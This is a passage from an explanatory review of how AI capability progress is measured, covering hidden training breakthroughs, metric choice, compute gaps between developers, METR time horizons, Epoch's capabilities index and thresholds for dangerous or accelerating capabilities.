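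Most such changes would leave no visible bump in the average loss. Suppose a model learns 100 equally common skills at 100 different times, and learning each skill suddenly cuts the loss on its examples from 2 nats to zero. The average loss then falls in steps of 0.02 nats, which look smooth on an ordinary graph.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden steps of this kind in a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by how their loss changed over time recovered the digit positions, but not the skill of carrying a digit. The team then picked the directions in parameter space along which the loss curved most, and estimated how much of each change in loss came from movement along each direction. Grouping these partial loss curves recovered both the digit positions and carrying. An example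 can depend on several skills learned at different times, so even its own loss curve may be too coarse to separate them.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar result in language data. In one training run, BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, improved in a series of separate breakthroughs, from long contexts to short ones, while its validation loss fell smoothly.

Pooling many models can blur transitions in the same way. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is useful evidence about the typical model of a given size. But if different model families improve suddenly at different sizes, the pooled curve will still rise gradually.

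A network's internal workings can change at different times from its behaviour. In *grokking*, a small network memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that in modular addition, the circuit for the general method grows gradually during the long plateau, and test accuracy jumps only when that circuit takes over from memorisation. In other controlled experiments, many attention heads improved gradually, but their combined effect changed sharply.

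*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets out the complexity-science view mentioned at the start, which requires evidence of internal reorganisation. In Berti and colleagues' summary of this view, a network has an emergent ability if a simpler internal description comes to predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights. Evidence about training dynamics and internal mechanisms therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that scoring produced a particular jump between model sizes, but it does show why a smooth total loss is a poor reason to deny that a model learned something suddenly.

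### Steady gains and sudden use

Some abrupt effects need no abrupt change in the model at all. Suppose it takes someone ten minutes to write a routine document and two minutes to check a model's draft, and a bad draft has to be thrown away. If a share s of drafts is good, the average time with the model is

2 + 10 × (1 − s)

Using the model takes an average of 11 minutes when 10% of drafts are good, 10 minutes at 20% and 9 minutes at 30%, compared with 10 minutes without it. The average time falls linearly, but the faster choice changes at 20% from never using the model to always using it. No continuous metric would remove that threshold, because it comes from the time spent checking drafts. This is consistent with the metric explanation, which does not address how useful a score is to its users.

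Such thresholds differ between people. If checking takes one minute for some users and five for others, they will start using the model at success rates anywhere from 10% to 50%. Total use will then rise gradually, even though each person starts abruptly.

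## What the choice of measure changes in forecasts and policy

Governments and companies want to know whether developers with small budgets will catch up with those that spend the most. The same models can support either answer, depending on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with one that keeps multiplying its spending. Cheaper chips and better algorithms increase both developers' *effective compute*, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements. The paper's estimates imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.8 a year on a fixed budget, and 11.4 a year if spending also triples annually.

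Suppose both developers start with a model that is right half the time. Accuracy follows the double-log law, and halving −log accuracy takes 90 times as much compute.

| Years | Accuracy, fixed budget | Accuracy, growing budget | Gap in points | Gap in log(1/error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 78.1% | 89.9% | 11.8 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 91.5% | 98.4% | 6.8 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 98.9% | 99.96% | 1.1 | 3.38 |

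The gap in accuracy widens and then narrows, while the gap in log(1/error) keeps growing. After 20 years, the models differ by about one percentage point in accuracy, but the cheaper one makes 29 times as many mistakes.

### When the gap closes

The paper proves that the gap always closes on a score with an upper bound. Both developers' effective compute grows without limit and the same curve converts it into a score, so both scores approach the same maximum. On an unbounded score, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that the score divided by log log C tends to zero. (The proof requires that the slope of the score against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

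The double logarithm appears because each developer's log C grows roughly in proportion to time. The ratio of the two developers' log C values settles at a constant, here 1.82, and a second logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference of 0.60. A score equal to log log C would therefore keep a gap of 0.60 between them. The square root of log log C grows more slowly, so the gap on that score shrinks toward zero. When errors are small, log(1/error) grows in proportion to log C, much faster than log log C, so the gap on that score grows without limit.

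That last result assumes that the error rate can fall to zero. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, log(1/error) levels off at 4.6 and the gap closes on this measure too. The theorems also don't establish when a gap will close, and it can widen for years first, as it does in the table.

The paper illustrates the choice with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the advantage of an expensive model eventually disappears. The other wants an agent that can finish the longest possible task within some error tolerance. If steps succeed independently, the length at which half of all tasks succeed is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. If we treat the table's accuracies as success rates per step, then after 20 years the cheaper model could complete half of all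 62-step tasks, and the expensive one half of all 1,800-step tasks.

Either engineer's preference could change. With the expensive model, the engineer who checks regularly would find a mistake once in about 2,600 checks instead of once in 89, and might reasonably check less often. Task length would then matter to that engineer too. The engineer who wants long tasks keeps benefiting from increases in task length only if longer tasks are worth more. If no project takes more than a year, a model that could work for ten years adds little. The formula for task length also assumes independent errors, although Sinha and colleagues found that errors can make later errors more likely.

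In chess, the value of extra strength can depend on the opponent. A player's strength can rise without limit, but the chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. An engine 1,000 times as strong as the world champion would win 99.9% of their games, excluding draws, so making it stronger hardly matters against people, though it still matters against another engine. The paper leaves out contests in which the reward depends only on rank, because a tiny lead can then win the whole reward.

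Export controls on chips can preserve a lasting lead if the value of an ability has no upper limit, but otherwise they only delay a rival whose effective compute keeps growing. A dangerous ability may do most of its harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, in which case cheap models will eventually be dangerous too.

### Compute or know-how

The convergence argument assumes that all developers get the same score from the same effective compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026) tests how much developers differ, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It leaves out reasoning models because the data don't include the compute they use when answering. The study corrects MMLU-Pro scores for guessing and fits

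log(Q/(1 − Q)) = a + b log₁₀ C + release period + developer + remainder

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log odds. At equal compute, models from the last release period had log odds 0.69 higher than those from the first. Progress shared by all developers therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. If the 0.69 is held fixed, lowering the slope of 0.79 by one standard error changes this factor to 14, and raising it by one standard error changes it to 5.

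Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in the logit scores and developer-specific methods for 14%. Nearly half remains unexplained, partly because models from the same developer differ so much. But the split changes with the question:

- **The best models.** The top score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer-specific methods 0.3, while effects specific to the two models subtracted 1.3.
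- **The cheapest model that reaches 15%.** The compute required fell 50-fold among the major developers. Shared progress and developer-specific methods contributed about equally to this saving.

Someone who wants to lead the field would conclude that compute matters most, while someone worried about what a small group can build would pay more attention to methods. The figures for proprietary models depend on outside estimates of their compute. If those models are excluded, the best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3 at 73%, and the contribution of compute falls to 1.5 but is still the largest.

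The study also tried asymmetric logits, replacing Q with Q^0.7 or Q^1.2 before taking the logit, and found very similar results. The shares are therefore robust to a mild change in the transformation, but this is not a severe test. On the ordinary logit scale, a rise from 1% to 5% counts for 65% as much as the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The two alternatives change that figure to 52% and 73%, whereas a double logarithm would reduce it to 22%, giving gains by weak models much less weight.

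### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

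METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually from the geometric mean of successful attempts. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log H − log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time and H is the horizon. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. METR then plots log H against the model's release date, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizontal axis is time, not compute, so the line reflects both larger training runs and better methods.

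If β is constant, the success rate on tasks of one fixed length is just a transformation of the horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* uses this to show the two developers' horizons diverging while their success rates converge, assuming METR's older doubling time of seven months. After five years, its formulas give horizons of 37 and 2.6 hours, with success rates on one-hour tasks of 96% and 69%. After ten years, the horizons are about 14,000 and 67 hours, but the success rates are almost 100% and 97%. The paper calls these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts.

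By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold each year.

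### The success rate and the tasks

A model's horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If the same logistic curve held at 99%, the horizon would be about 7 seconds. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart doesn't measure reliable performance. METR replies that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks and be more sensitive to broken ones.

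If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 50% horizon would be only 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was 10.7 times. Differences between tasks probably explain much of this gap. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore describes average success across two-hour tasks, and the success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower.

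The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raises the implied annual growth from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9.

Estimates of individual horizons are even less certain. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons, and the correction lowered some by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained to limit the estimate. At 131 days per doubling, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. Metavert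 also says that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

### Is an hour always the same size?

A logarithmic axis shows every tenfold increase in task length as equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 models, using flexible curves to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

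This complicates claims about acceleration but doesn't necessarily weaken them. By Lee's figures, horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, mostly across the flat part, and then to 12 hours by February 2026, across the steep part. If the 12-hour estimate is roughly right, the later gain in ability was larger than the METR chart suggests.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would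 change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, and the available data could not show whether they were.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, though it found similar exponential trends in other domains. This reply supports the exponential trend better than it supports any particular estimate of the horizon in hours.

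OpenAI's figures for its own research work show how large the difference can be. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these success rates:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures puts the 50% horizon at roughly two hours, far below the working-week horizon on METR's tasks. The same calculation for March gives 50 minutes. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved most on the longer tasks. These estimates are rough, since each curve has only two points and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond them. They are consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June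 to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Measuring performance by cost gives another result. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. In a contest to train a small language model faster, METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Above those budgets, people achieved more for the same money.

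### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids dependence on a single set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

Q = 1/(1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and z and d are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The formula gives exactly the same scores if we replace θ and z with their exponentials, u and v, and write

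Q = u^d/(u^d + v^d)

No benchmark result can favour θ over an exponential transformation of it. Yet a model family that gains one point of θ every year improves steadily on the first scale and exponentially on the second. Lewis (2026) makes this a general objection in *General capability*, arguing that saying how much faster AI is improving requires a scale on which every unit means the same amount of ability, and that no such scale exists.

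The objection matters because Anthropic uses its own version of the index to track the speed of its research. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Changing the index's unit or zero point would not affect that ratio, but taking its exponential would. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

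Two measures can also give different impressions of the same model. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon alarmed some observers, but Marcus cites a graph by Naam that shows the model close to the existing trend on Epoch's index.

### Early warning without a date

For dangerous abilities, a continuous measure can show improvement that a pass/fail test misses. Suppose a model's chance of completing a harmful task rises from 6 in a million to 1 in 8,000 within a year. A test with 100 attempts would almost certainly record zero successes both times, while the negative natural log of the success rate would fall from about 12 to 9.

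That trend is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine when the danger will arrive. If −log(success rate) falls by 3 every year, the success rate reaches 50% after 3.8 years. If it falls by a quarter every year, as under a power law with steadily growing compute, it takes 9.9 years to reach 50%. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly. The forecasts for a 1% success rate are closer, at 2.5 and 3.3 years, and 1% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. So the forecast also depends on which success rate counts as dangerous, which can't be determined from the trend.

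In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), by February 2026 the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete with 80% success, and two later models then beat that trend. A 16-fold increase would take 32 months at the earlier rate and 19 at the later one. The institute said that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach particular capability thresholds or how well it will perform against defended systems.

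Anthropic's safety documents apply a threshold to the speed of progress itself. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Its August 2026 risk report said that it did not believe its models had reached that point. Later estimates of the speed-up moved closer to the line:

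| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's review, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |

The Opus figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the Haiku figure from Infobae. METR estimated an overall factor of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which spans the threshold. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the scale of the index, the baseline years and the inclusion of models that the public can't test.

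In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has proposed a different measure for pacing AI development, the perplexity of its base models. Like the pretraining loss, perplexity falls regularly as compute grows and has a floor. A limit on how far it may fall each year would therefore become looser over time. Suppose the floor is a perplexity of 5 and halving the excess loss takes 90 times as much compute. A fall in perplexity from 6.0 to 5.9 then takes 1.9 times as much compute, but a fall from 5.2 to 5.1 takes about 85 times as much.
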